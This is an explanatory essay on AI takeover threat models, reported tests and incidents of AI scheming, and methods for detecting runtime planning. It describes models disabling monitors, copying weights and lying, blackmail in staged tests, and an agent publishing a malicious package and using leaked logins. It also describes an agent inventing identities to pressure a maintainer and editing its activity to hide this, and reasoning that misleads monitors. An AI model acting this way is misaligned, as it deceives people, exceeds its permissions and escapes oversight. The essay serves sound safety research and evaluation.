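| One change to the example | Takeover appeals if the chance of success is above |
|---|---|
| No change | 80% |
| The compliant option is worth 30 | 60% |
| Failure is worth −200 | 90% |
| The path costs 40 | No chance is high enough |
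| The AI must split the gain with another AI, so success is worth 50 | No chance is high enough |
| Success is worth 1,000 | 11% |

An AI that is content with its job will attempt a takeover only if it thinks success is very likely, while one with enormous ambitions will accept worse odds. Developers can therefore reduce the risk without making takeover impossible or giving the AI perfect values. They can make success less likely with better security, strengthen the AI's dislike of lying, or make compliance more attractive to it. They could also make failure worse for the AI, but Carlsmith urges great caution here, for ethical and practical reasons.

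The *p* in the calculation is the AI's own estimate, and it may be wrong. Richens and colleagues' theorem is compatible with even a very capable agent misjudging the probability of unlikely events. An overconfident AI might attempt a takeover that was always going to fail, which could do a lot of damage but would also give people a warning.

Carlsmith does not assume that an AI literally makes calculations like this. Some of its inhibitions may work as strict rules, so that no prize is large enough to make it lie. The traditional worry about such rules is that a clever AI will find a plan that technically obeys them. Carlsmith thinks this may be less of a problem in practice if developers can instil a broad set of rules, such as not manipulating people, not hacking anything, and not doing anything that people would object to at the time.

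The calculation also shows why older arguments about AI takeover could include so little about incentives. They usually assumed a superintelligent AI with a *decisive strategic advantage*, Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to achieve complete world domination. If success is almost certain, the AI can ignore how bad failure would be. If there are also many paths to power, it can choose one it hardly objects to. The comparison is then between 100 for controlling the world and 60 for doing its job, and the AI will prefer takeover if it values the first even slightly more than the second.

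Carlsmith finds it disturbingly plausible, but not obvious, that the first superintelligent AI would have such an advantage if AI capabilities rose very quickly. By then, slightly weaker AIs would probably be helping with security and monitoring, and rival companies would have powerful AIs of their own. But these other AIs might join a takeover attempt or go rogue separately. He expects people to end up depending on powerful AIs choosing not to take control, unless efforts to restrict what AIs can do are very successful.

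### Thorstad's objections

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, argues that the case for expecting AIs to make that choice badly is much weaker than its defenders think. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims:

- Power would help with a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of intelligent agents would pursue power.
- They would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

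The AI takeover argument depends on the last claim, but many of its defenders argue mainly for the first. Thorstad says money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. He adds that most people would find world domination rather unappealing.

Carlsmith has conceded much of this. He now thinks his 2021 report left instrumental convergence too vague, and he compares the AI's options to make the idea more precise. In the invented example, Thorstad might object to the robbery or to its result. If he only dislikes robbing, an easier path to the prize might tempt him. If he dislikes the result, he would rather not have the prize, however easy it was to get. Similarly, an AI that strongly wanted people to remain in control would not want to take over, even if takeover were easy.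 The dispute is therefore largely about whether training will reliably produce such an AI.

Thorstad accepts that training will leave AIs with somewhat wrong goals. But an AI that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea is misaligned without being dangerous. To attempt a takeover, an AI would have to care far too little about whether it disempowers humanity, or care so much about something else that disempowering humanity hardly mattered by comparison. He thinks the usual examples of training gone wrong show nothing this severe. In one of them, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys was put in a place with plenty of keys, where it collected keys and ignored the chests. That agent was very simple, and any modern language model could explain its mistake. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to cure cancer faster, it refused and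 gave sensible moral reasons.

However, an AI's answer in a chat is weak evidence of what it will do as an agent in the middle of a job. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic recalls that Claude Fable 5 found reasons to engage in price-fixing in a business test, although it had earlier described the practice as unethical. This undermines Thorstad's use of the GPT-4o answer, but it doesn't show that an AI would give up its moral judgements over something as large as a takeover.

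Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, raised a related *wise fool* problem. Arguments that an AI would attempt a takeover often describe an AI that is wise enough to overpower humanity but too foolish to grasp why it shouldn't. Carlsmith's sociopath suggests a reply, since he could understand why robbery is wrong and not care. Thorstad treats moral understanding and moral motivation separately, and he thinks defenders of these arguments must argue that an AI would lack moral motivation in this way instead of assuming it.

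He is most persuasive about attempts to prove mathematically that AIs will seek power. The best known is a 2021 theorem by Alex Turner, who later defended much of Belrose and Pope's case, and several colleagues. For example, suppose an agent can choose any one of ten states and remain there for good, and one of them is being shut down. If the states are assigned ten different rewards in every possible order, shutdown has the highest reward in only a tenth of the orders, and the best policy avoids it in the rest. In the theorem's terms, the best policy for "most" reward functions keeps options open.

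Thorstad objects to using this result to predict takeover, because an agent can avoid being switched off without trying to disempower anyone. The result also depends on how the states are counted. Suppose designers replace the shutdown state with a "Dreamland" of 91 harmless states, which the agent can never leave and where it can only count sheep. By the same reasoning, 91% of orders now favour Dreamland, so the danger appears to be gone. A defender could object that a sophisticated agent would regard the Dreamland states as much the same, but then we can no longer infer much about shutdown from the number of states either.

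Thorstad's last objection is that training does not shuffle rewards at random. In his example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would turn him into a robber, but it doesn't follow that he only narrowly escaped becoming one. Belrose and Pope made a similar objection to arguments that count the goals that would lead an AI to scheme.

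These are good reasons not to treat the theorem as a forecast. They weaken Carlsmith's 2025 argument less, because it does not count reward functions and depends on what a particular AI wants and can do. Better evidence on that comes from how real models behave when breaking a rule would help them.

### Tests that supply the motive

In December 2024, the evaluation group Apollo Research published tests of *in-context scheming*. A model received a goal, often with an instruction to pursue it at all costs, and discovered while working that its developers had different aims. Some models disabled a monitoring program or tried to copy what they took to be their own weights to another server. When asked, some denied having done so. Their written reasoning often set out the scheme step by step.

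The tests showed that language models could recognise a rogue option, plan a few steps towards it and act on the plan. But the researchers had supplied the goal, the conflict and the means, so the models did not have to search widely for such an option. The results also give little evidence about whether the models would have pursued one without such a forceful instruction. These models are now two years old and far weaker than current ones.

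Anthropic's *agentic misalignment* tests of 2025 covered 16 models from several companies. The best-known scenario involves an executive's affair, and Anthropic later used it to study Sonnet 4.5's unspoken words. In one version, Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 96% of runs. The researchers had deliberately left the model few other ways to protect itself or its goal, which made the compliant option very poor in the threshold calculation. The test therefore shows what a model might do under that pressure, but not how often the pressure arises.

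In another version, Opus 4 had to consider whether the situation was real. It attempted blackmail in 55% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was being tested. Threatening one person to stay in service is also a much smaller plan than a takeover. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) records Anthropic's view that the risk of sabotage from Opus 4 and its successor, Opus 4.1, was very low but not negligible.

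### Rule-breaking on the real internet

Models have since broken rules outside staged scenarios, mostly in small ways. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, bypassed a token or fee requirement for accessing data, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact. These shortcuts may show that a model will break a rule to complete its task, but they are not evidence that it would seek power once the task is over.

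The four incidents in Anthropic's September assessment were more serious. All began as *capture-the-flag* exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of data. The models were told they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected.

The incident involving Claude Mythos 5 contains the most planning. The model read that a user of the practice system would regularly install a software package that nobody had yet registered on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. It decided to register the name, upload malicious code and wait for the user to install it. This required a PyPI account, which required an email address. Mythos 5 tried many email providers, looked for a phone number to register with one of them, and searched for cryptocurrency to pay for the number, before finding a disposable email service that PyPI accepted.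 Fifteen outside systems installed the package, apparently all belonging to security companies that scan new software. One system leaked its login details, which Mythos 5 used to enter the company's live database.

Mythos 5 chose this plan within its first 70 actions and published the package about 1,300 actions later, so it could clearly stick to a plan. It also sought money, accounts and other people's passwords, the kinds of resources one would expect from arguments about instrumental convergence, but it sought them to find the flag. Anthropic found no sign of a goal beyond the assigned exercise in any of the four incidents.

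It is less clear how far planning drove each action. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that the internet around it was a simulation. Anthropic replayed the moment when the model was about to commit to the upload and added evidence that its surroundings were real. This evidence raised the share of replays in which the model acknowledged that they might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the model acted outside its sandbox in about 45% of replays with or without it. If the model had been choosing its actions by predicting their effects, and had cared much about avoiding harm to strangers, it should have changed course more often. When one added line stated that the host was live on the public internet, the model never continued with the upload by that route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do it.

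Momentum seems to explain part of this. When Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the named targets were in scope, Mythos 5 stopped at once in 90% of replays. When three of the model's own turns came between the reminder and the next action, it stopped in only 40%. The model seems to have been continuing out of habit more than comparing its options afresh at each step. Such a habit is still a concern, because an agent with that much momentum might also persist with a harmful plan after the reasons for it had gone.

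Two of the other models tried to stop, or would have if they could. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target and tried eight times during the run to abandon the exercise, but the command didn't work. An internal research model also lost its target and went on to attack an unrelated one. When Anthropic replayed that run with a penalty-free way to quit, the model quit every time within four turns of finding that the target was gone. An agent that secretly valued its access to the internet would have had a reason not to quit.

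Claude Opus 4.7 knew that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. In replays, it kept interacting with the company's site about 69% of the time. A notice on the site forbidding access reduced this to 23%, and a direct note from the operator reduced it to zero. So the model changed its behaviour when told about authorisation, but it hardly ever raised the question unprompted.

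### Concealment without a takeover

Anthropic says the models in the four incidents reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, but did not try to conceal what they had done or work with other agents. It scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and found no other cases as serious.

Mythos 5's explanations still depended somewhat on who would read them. It admitted possible real-world harm in 27% of its answers when the question came as a private note that its operators would not see, and in 13% otherwise. A model's written reasoning can also evidently mislead a monitor even when the model has no plan to deceive it. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, but about half when the reasoning was removed.

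A separate case from July 2026 falls outside the finding of no concealment. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity exercise that AISI ran 122 times with several models, this time deliberately giving them internet access. In ten runs, agents took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), nine of those were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5. The other involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

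In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It looked up the project's maintainers, invented several online identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer refused to approve the code. Another agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with instructions for using its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

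This is much closer to what a takeover would require. The agent had to predict how people would react, deceive them and adjust when they became suspicious, and nobody had told it to do any of this. But AISI attributes the behaviour to persistence with the exercise. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the exercise seem impossible by legitimate means, but this does not fully explain the behaviour, because agents also broke the rules in runs where they had what they needed to solve it properly. None of them tried to break out of the sandbox that separated them from AISI's own systems. AISI could not establish when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

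If these agents already have much of the necessary ability, the risk depends heavily on the goals training gives them. Anthropic had trained one version of Mythos 5 on tasks with a legitimate obstacle, where it could earn a reward only by accepting failure. Its staff found a version trained without those tasks much more usable, so Anthropic released that one, a decision it now considers a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained on a wider range of such tasks showed much less biased reasoning. In Carlsmith's terms, this kind of training makes the compliant option more attractive, even when complying means failing at the task.

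In a simulated version of the incidents, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1, both newer models. The newer models took such actions only after writing, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about how far the results apply to the real internet.

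## How to test a policy for runtime planning

Many tests for planning are based on the principle that an agent that chooses by predicting consequences should choose differently when the consequences change. Anthropic relied on this principle when it replayed Mythos 5's decisions with one fact changed. Psychologists developed some of the best of these tests for animals, and they have also found several ways for an agent to pass them without planning.

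### Changing what an outcome is worth

A *devaluation* test makes an outcome less attractive, then checks whether the agent stops working for it before it can learn from the result. Adams and Dickinson did this by making rats sick. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* (Manusky, Green and colleagues, 2026) used a gentler method. Mice learned to press a lever for a chocolate or vanilla drink. Before the test, each mouse could drink as much of that flavour as it wanted for 45 minutes. It then had ten minutes with the lever, which no longer delivered anything, because a mouse that pressed from habit could otherwise have tasted the drink, lost interest and learned to stop. On another day, the mouse filled up on the other flavour, which showed whether it was tired of one drink or simply full.

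Mice that had spent two days on the final training schedule pressed a lever clearly less when they had just eaten their fill of the flavour it delivered, but mice that had spent seven days on it pressed about as much either way. When the researchers suppressed a brain region involved in habits, the heavily trained mice's pressing again depended on whether they had just eaten their fill of that flavour. An agent that fails a devaluation test like this one may therefore still be able to plan.

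Suppose an AI agent compiles a report every week, and a message in its files shows that the report's only reader has left the company. A planner should question whether to carry on, while a reactive policy would compile the report as usual. The news has to be indirect, since a language model told by the user that nobody wants the report may stop because training rewarded it for following instructions like that.

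An agent can also pass by using a *successor representation*, as *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* explains. For each situation *s*, the agent stores how often it expects to visit every later situation *s′*, with distant visits counting for less. It then calculates a value:

V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) · w(s′)

Here *M* is the stored number of visits and *w* is the reward in each place. In the two-tunnel example, the agent has stored that the right tunnel leads to one visit to the right room. When the reward in that room rises from 3 to 10, the tunnel's value rises immediately, and the agent turns right without working through any sequence of actions.

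A *detour* test can expose this shortcut. The agent learns the shortest route to a reward, then sees a barrier appear across it. A planner with a map can work out the best remaining route before its next trip. An agent that relies on stored visit counts will still head for the barrier until it corrects those counts, either from experience or through background updates like those Dyna makes to its values. Changing where actions lead is therefore a harder test than changing what the outcomes are worth.

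### The two-step task

A devaluation test yields only a few informative choices from each animal, but the *two-step task*, which the neuroscientist Nathaniel Daw and his colleagues introduced in 2011, can yield thousands. In a simplified version, the agent chooses between actions A and B. A usually leads to room *a* and B to room *b*, but occasionally each leads to the other room. Each room sometimes contains a reward, and which room is more likely to contain one changes over time.

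The most informative trials are those in which the agent picks A, reaches room *b* through a rare swap, and finds a reward. An agent that simply repeats rewarded actions will tend to pick A again, while a planner will tend to switch to B because B usually leads to room *b*.

| What happened after the agent chose A | Simple reactive agent's next choice | Planner's next choice |
|---|---|---|
| Reached room *a*, found a reward | A | A |
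| Reached room *a*, found nothing | B | B |
| Reached room *b*, found a reward | A | B |
| Reached room *b*, found nothing | B | A |

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, gave a version of this task to a recurrent network trained with a model-free algorithm. Choosing A led to room *a* 75% of the time in every episode, but the better room varied between episodes, so the network had to use its memory to work out which one it was. The network's choices showed the planner's pattern perfectly. *Been There, Done That* (2018) called this a remarkable result for model-free training, but Wang and colleagues suspected that their network was relying on a more elaborate kind of habit.

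In *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015) simulated two such habits. Their *reward-as-cue* agent follows four fixed rules. It chooses A after a reward in room *a* or no reward in room *b*, and B after a reward in room *b* or no reward in room *a*. These rules reproduce the planner's column in the table, although the agent never predicts where either action leads. Model-free learning can find them because the last result is a useful clue to which action to choose next.

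The *latent-state* agent is harder to distinguish from a planner. It keeps a running estimate of which room is better and responds to each estimate with a fixed action. Suppose the better room pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the agent starts undecided. If the better room stays the same, one reward in room *a* raises the probability that *a* is better to 80%, and a second raises it to 94%. The agent then picks A out of habit. In the simulations, it earned about as much as a planner and behaved very similarly.

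Researchers can recognise the reward-as-cue habit because only the last trial affects it. To distinguish the latent-state agent from a planner, Akam, Costa and Dayan fitted models of both to 100,000 simulated trials per agent, and expected real animals to be harder to classify. Blanco-Pozo, Akam and Walton (2024), in *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference*, had more than 180,000 trials from 18 mice but could not tell from behaviour alone whether the mice were planning or combining an estimate of the better port with a habit.

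Recordings of dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in learning from reward, provided more evidence. A reward at one port reduced the dopamine response when the mouse next reached the other port. This suggests that the mice were tracking which port was better, whereas the standard planning model learns a separate value for each port. The recordings do not rule out every kind of planning, since a planner could also track which port was better.

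A simple reactive agent can appear to plan if researchers analyse its choices carelessly. When it strongly prefers one action, that action is usually the right one, and the right action more often leads to a reward by the usual route. The agent then repeats the action because it already preferred it, but the researchers attribute the repetition to the combination of route and reward. Akam, Costa and Dayan found that this error was serious in their simplified task, and that they could remove it by accounting for whether the previous choice had been correct.

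Failing the task can also be misleading, because an agent that can plan has no reason to do so if planning earns it nothing. In the original version, which is very random, a simulated planner found a reward on 55.7% of trials and a simple reactive agent on 55.8%. In the simplified version, the planner reached 64.9% and the reactive agent 59.4%. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* reports the same problem with the original version, also from simulations.

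Akam, Rodrigues-Vaz and colleagues (2021), in *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection*, made the habits less useful by occasionally reversing where the actions led. After a reversal, a rule like "reward in room *a*, so choose A" leads to the wrong choice. Mice in this version behaved very differently from mice in a version without reversals, and a mixture of planning and habit best explained their choices.

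However, there are still only four combinations of better room and current route, so a network with enough training could learn to recognise each one and respond from habit. A more convincing test would need a problem whose structure the network has never seen.

### Familiar steps in a new combination

Suppose an agent in a video game has learned three skills on separate levels: pushing a crate onto a switch to open a door, turning a valve to drain a pool, and carrying a battery to a lift. In the test, the battery is at the bottom of a pool, and the valve is behind a door that opens only when the crate is on the switch. The agent has to put these steps in the right order on its first attempt. If four decisions matter and each has six options, an agent choosing at random has a 1 in 1,296 chance of succeeding.

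A reactive policy may succeed if each step reveals a cue for the next. For example, the agent may see a valve when the door opens and turn it because it has always turned valves. Ashcraft and colleagues' agents combined honest work and treachery in a similar way. To keep a reactive policy from succeeding, the level needs a tempting mistake, such as a nearer switch that gives a small reward for the crate but locks the door permanently. An agent that works out the consequences of each push should avoid that switch.

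The agent should also have only one attempt, because with enough retries it could find the solution by trial and error. Researchers should separately check that the agent knows what each step does. Otherwise a competent planner with one false belief about valves would fail the test and look like a reactive policy.

Language models are harder to test this way because their training text contains many puzzles and solutions. Researchers can make up new rules for each test and describe them to the model just before it starts. The model is then less likely to have memorised a solution, though the puzzle may still resemble a familiar one with different names.

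### Giving the agent more time

To test whether a policy plans at runtime, Garfinkel proposed giving it more computation while keeping its weights and the situation the same, and seeing whether its decisions improve.

But some policies can improve with more computation even if they never predict a consequence. Suppose a reactive policy picks the better of two actions 60% of the time, with independent errors. If it makes the choice 11 times and takes a majority vote, it will be right about 75% of the time. A recurrent network might also use the extra computation to recognise its situation more accurately. To distinguish these benefits from planning, researchers can check which situations show the improvement. A planner should gain most where an attractive first move causes trouble several steps later, as the Sokoban agent did.

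If extra time doesn't improve the agent's performance, the agent may still be planning. It may have already finished its plan, or its design may not let it use the extra time. Leela's network looks ahead within a single pass through its layers, so it would fail this test unless someone turned its search on.

### Taking away the written reasoning

Researchers can also make a language model act without writing out its reasoning first. If its success rate falls from 80% to 20%, the model probably relied heavily on the written reasoning. If the rate stays at 80%, the model may be planning in its activations, or it may have memorised a good response. So the test is better at showing where a model plans than whether it plans. It is more informative on problems that are new to the model, because memorised answers are less likely to help there.

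A model that has always written out its reasoning before acting may score lower without that step simply because the format is unfamiliar. For comparison, researchers can let it write the same amount of irrelevant text, which gives it extra computation without a written plan. They also need to check that it hasn't moved its reasoning elsewhere, such as into comments in its code.

Changing one prediction in an agent's written plan is often more informative than removing the whole plan. Suppose an agent has written that the new server has plenty of disk space, and researchers change this to say that the disk is nearly full. If the agent is following its written plan, it should make room or choose another disk. If it copies the files anyway, it may have acted on something other than that prediction. It may also have seen the real disk and ignored the false statement, so researchers need to change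 a prediction that the agent cannot easily check. Even a plan that passes this test may leave out the agent's reasons for choosing its goal.

### Reading and changing predictions inside the network

Tests of a policy's internals can find plans that never appear in text. Researchers start with a probe and follow it with a causal intervention, as in the studies of Sokoban, chess and language models. They also need controls, such as an equally large change in a random direction or the same change in a situation where it should have no effect.

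A reactive policy with a fixed routine can also represent its next few actions, so changing one of those representations could alter its behaviour even if it doesn't plan. Researchers can get stronger evidence of planning by changing the *predicted result* of an option and leaving the option itself alone. In the two-tunnel example, they would change what the agent expects to find in the right room. If it then chooses a different tunnel, its prediction probably helped determine the choice.

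In a similar experiment with mice, Akam, Rodrigues-Vaz and colleagues recorded 2,385 neurons in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region at the front of the brain, and found activity that predicted which port an action would lead to. When they used light to suppress the region, the mice made less use of what they had just observed about where actions led, but rewards still made them repeat their choices. The second result is a useful control because it shows that the mice had not simply become worse at the whole task.

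A negative result is much weaker evidence, because the probe or the intervention may miss part of the plan. A large intervention can also push the network into a state it would never reach on its own, so its response may reveal little about how it normally works. Developers have the access these tests require, but outside evaluators often don't.

### How much several passes are worth

No single test is conclusive, but several together can make a strong case. In a hypothetical example, researchers think there is a 30% chance that a policy plans, and their test is passed by 80% of planners and 20% of other policies. Among 1,000 such policies, 240 of the 300 planners and 140 of the 700 others would pass. A policy that passes therefore has a 63% chance (240 in 380) of being a planner.

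If a second test has the same pass rates and is independent of the first, 192 planners and 28 other policies would pass both. The probability that a policy is a planner rises to 192 in 220, or 87%, if it passes both tests. If it passes one and fails the other, the results cancel out and the probability returns to 30%.

Real tests are rarely independent, because the same shortcut often works on more than one of them. A network with the latent-state habit could pass ten versions of the two-step task with different pictures in the rooms. In the extreme case, the same policies pass every version, and the probability that a passing policy is a planner stays at 63% however many versions researchers use. If instead 90% of the planners that passed the first test also passed a second, along with half of the other policies that did, the probability would rise to about 76%.

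Tests can also reflect their designers' assumptions. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents that work on long tasks, points out that training methods and benchmarks often rely on similar ideas about what counts as progress on a half-finished task. An agent could do well on a benchmark because it learned to satisfy those ideas in training.

It therefore helps to combine tests that have different weaknesses, such as a detour test and a test that changes the network's predictions. Researchers also need realistic pass rates, which they can estimate by running each test on systems whose workings they already know, as Akam, Costa and Dayan did with their simulated agents. But pass rates for small simulated agents may be very different from those for a large language model.

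### Harmless tasks that need similar skills

Letting an AI attempt a takeover would be too dangerous a way to measure whether it could succeed, so researchers need safer tasks that require the same kind of planning. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar et al., 2023) defines *long-horizon planning* as the ability to make plans with many interdependent steps, often over a long time and in many domains. A model with this ability can also adapt to unexpected obstacles and to opponents, and can plan in unfamiliar settings without relying heavily on trial and error.

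The last condition matters most for takeover, because an AI could hardly rehearse a takeover and would have to predict how people would respond. Pilditch (2024) argues in *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* that long-horizon planning depends on this kind of reasoning from incomplete information. He warns that developers may be unable to detect the planning ability that depends on this reasoning unless they test the reasoning directly.

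A suitable task could be a simulated trade negotiation between several companies. The agent would get one attempt, under newly invented rules. It would have to work out what the other companies wanted and keep to a strategy for hundreds of moves, while researchers introduced a new rival or broke an agreement partway through. Before each important move, it would have to predict how the other companies would respond. Another harmless measure, which Shevlane and colleagues suggest for the related skill of political strategy, is how well a model does in forecasting competitions about world affairs.

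Comparing first attempts with later ones would show how much the agent relies on practice. If one agent succeeds 5% of the time on its first attempt and 60% on its tenth, and another succeeds 50% of the time from the start, the second is closer to meeting the definition, although its tenth attempt may be no better. METR's time horizons do not show this difference clearly, because software tasks usually let the agent retry.

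An agent's score also depends on the software around it, which may store its notes, divide up the work or restart it after an error. *The Horizon Gap* calls separating this help from the model's own ability the most consequential open measurement problem in the field. Researchers could test the same model with several kinds of supporting software. For safety, the best result matters most, since somebody may later run the model with equally good software.

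Good performance on these tasks would show that a model has some of the skills a takeover needs. Poor performance is weaker evidence that it lacks them, because the task may differ from the real world in an important way, or the model may have recognised the test and deliberately underperformed. Training the model on similar tasks makes it harder to underperform deliberately, but may also teach it the skills the developers are testing for.

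### Three different claims about safety

A developer who says that an AI will not carry out a planned takeover could mean any of three things:

- The AI *cannot* make such plans.
- It *does not consider* them, although it could make them.
- It *is not driven by* them, even if it considers them.

Shevlane and colleagues separate tests of what a model can do from tests of whether it tends to use its abilities harmfully. The claim that an AI cannot plan a takeover is about capability. The most relevant tests of it are stand-in tasks and new combinations of familiar steps, and researchers should give the AI extra computation and good supporting software. Repeated failure under those conditions is reasonable evidence for the claim, at least until someone improves the model. A few impressive successes would put the claim in doubt.

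It is harder to show that an AI does not consider takeover plans. Behaviour is little help, since people can behave the same way for different reasons, like Carlsmith's honest employee and the sociopath who hasn't thought of robbery. Researchers would have to look for takeover plans in the AI's written reasoning and activations during realistic work, and they could miss them in either place.

Testers would also need very many runs. If they examine 3,000 runs and never find the policy considering a takeover, they can be 95% confident that it does so in fewer than about one run in 1,000. This assumes that their method would detect every case and that the test runs resemble real use. A rate just below that limit would still produce nearly a thousand cases in a million real tasks.

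Researchers can test whether plans drive an AI's behaviour by changing its predictions and seeing how it responds. For example, an agent in a simulated company might be able to take control of a budget it has no permission to manage. Researchers could vary its apparent chance of success from 10% to 90%. If the agent leaves the budget alone at 10% but takes it at 90%, its restraint depends on the odds, much as in Carlsmith's comparison of rogue and compliant options. If it refuses at every level, something other than the odds is restraining it. Internal tests may then show whether it dislikes the result or is only cautious by habit.

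Shevlane and colleagues recommend treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misused it or that its goals were bad. Under this rule, a developer who can no longer claim that an AI *cannot* plan a takeover needs very strong evidence about what it tends to do. That evidence is harder to get than evidence about its abilities, and the AI has also become more capable of interfering with the tests.

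### Whether testing can be both safe and informative

According to *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026), some methods can accurately estimate the rate of rare failures by steering the system towards them, but this may be dangerous if the failures are severe. If an agent might attempt a takeover, even one failure could be unacceptable.

Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, a policy article in *Science*, argue that this problem has no safe solution for sufficiently capable *long-term planning agents*. Their co-authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They think that such agents would have an incentive to deceive people and escape their control, whether or not reinforcement learning produced them. The difficulty with testing runs like this:

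1. If a test gives the agent a real opportunity to gain power, the test itself could cause irreversible harm.
2. If the opportunity is fake, a sufficiently capable agent may realise this and behave well until it has a real one.
3. So a test that is safe may not reveal what the agent would do when it mattered.

Cohen and colleagues therefore propose that governments prohibit developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and strictly control the resources needed to build them.

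The argument depends on the agent reliably recognising tests and having a reason to hide its intentions. Current agents still make mistakes about whether their surroundings are real, as Mythos 5 did, so tests can still reveal bad behaviour. But developers are making agents better at understanding their surroundings, so these mistakes are not a good reason to rely on the same tests later.

Internal tests could let researchers look for a dangerous plan without giving the agent a chance to carry it out, but existing methods are not ready for this. Researchers still cannot fully explain the small Sokoban network, and they would need to be confident that they had not missed a plan in a vastly larger system.

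Shevlane and colleagues earlier proposed a more gradual approach. Developers would test weaker models before training a stronger one, forecast the stronger model's abilities, and delay training it if the results were worrying. After release, they would increase the model's access to the outside world as evidence of its safety accumulated. This could work well if dangerous abilities develop gradually. Cohen and colleagues' argument is strongest if an agent could behave well throughout the release because it was waiting for more access.

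Takayuki Osogami, a researcher at IBM, agrees with Cohen and colleagues that some long-term planning agents should never exist but disagrees about how to identify them. In *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (Osogami, 2025), he notes that the only specific measure they suggest is the computation used in training. The European Union's AI Act uses a similar measure, presuming that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

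A common estimate of training computation is

C ≈ 6 · N · D

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens in the training text. Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, comes to about 4 × 10²⁵ operations, well above the threshold. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on the same amount of text would need about 6 × 10²⁴ and fall below it.

Osogami objects that this formula leaves out all the planning an agent does at runtime. Jones's experiments with Hex showed that extra search can make up for less training. A developer could therefore stay below a training limit and recover some of the lost ability by searching more at runtime.

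A limit on test-time compute would have problems of its own. Researchers know less about how abilities grow with test-time compute than with training compute, and the growth depends on the task and the model. Several people could run copies of the same agent, which would increase the chance that one copy found a dangerous loophole. Agents can also save the results of one run for use in another, so it isn't obvious where a run begins and ends. If an agent keeps learning while in use, even the distinction between training and runtime becomes unclear.

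Osogami would instead limit how many actions an agent may take in a row without human involvement. In the simplest version, if experience has shown that sequences of up to T − 1 actions carry very low risk, regulators would allow sequences of T. The limit would apply to any agent, however its developers built it, and an agent can count its own actions even when nobody can fully observe its surroundings.

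But one action can start a program that carries out thousands more. An agent could also continue a harmful plan across many approved sequences, particularly if the people approving them had little time to check. And the risk added by each extra action might be too small to notice but become large over a million actions.

The two measures also apply at different times. To enforce a rule against building a system, a regulator must be able to apply the measure before the system exists, and training computation can be calculated that early. A limit on autonomous actions takes effect only once the agent is in use, and works only if the operator obeys it.
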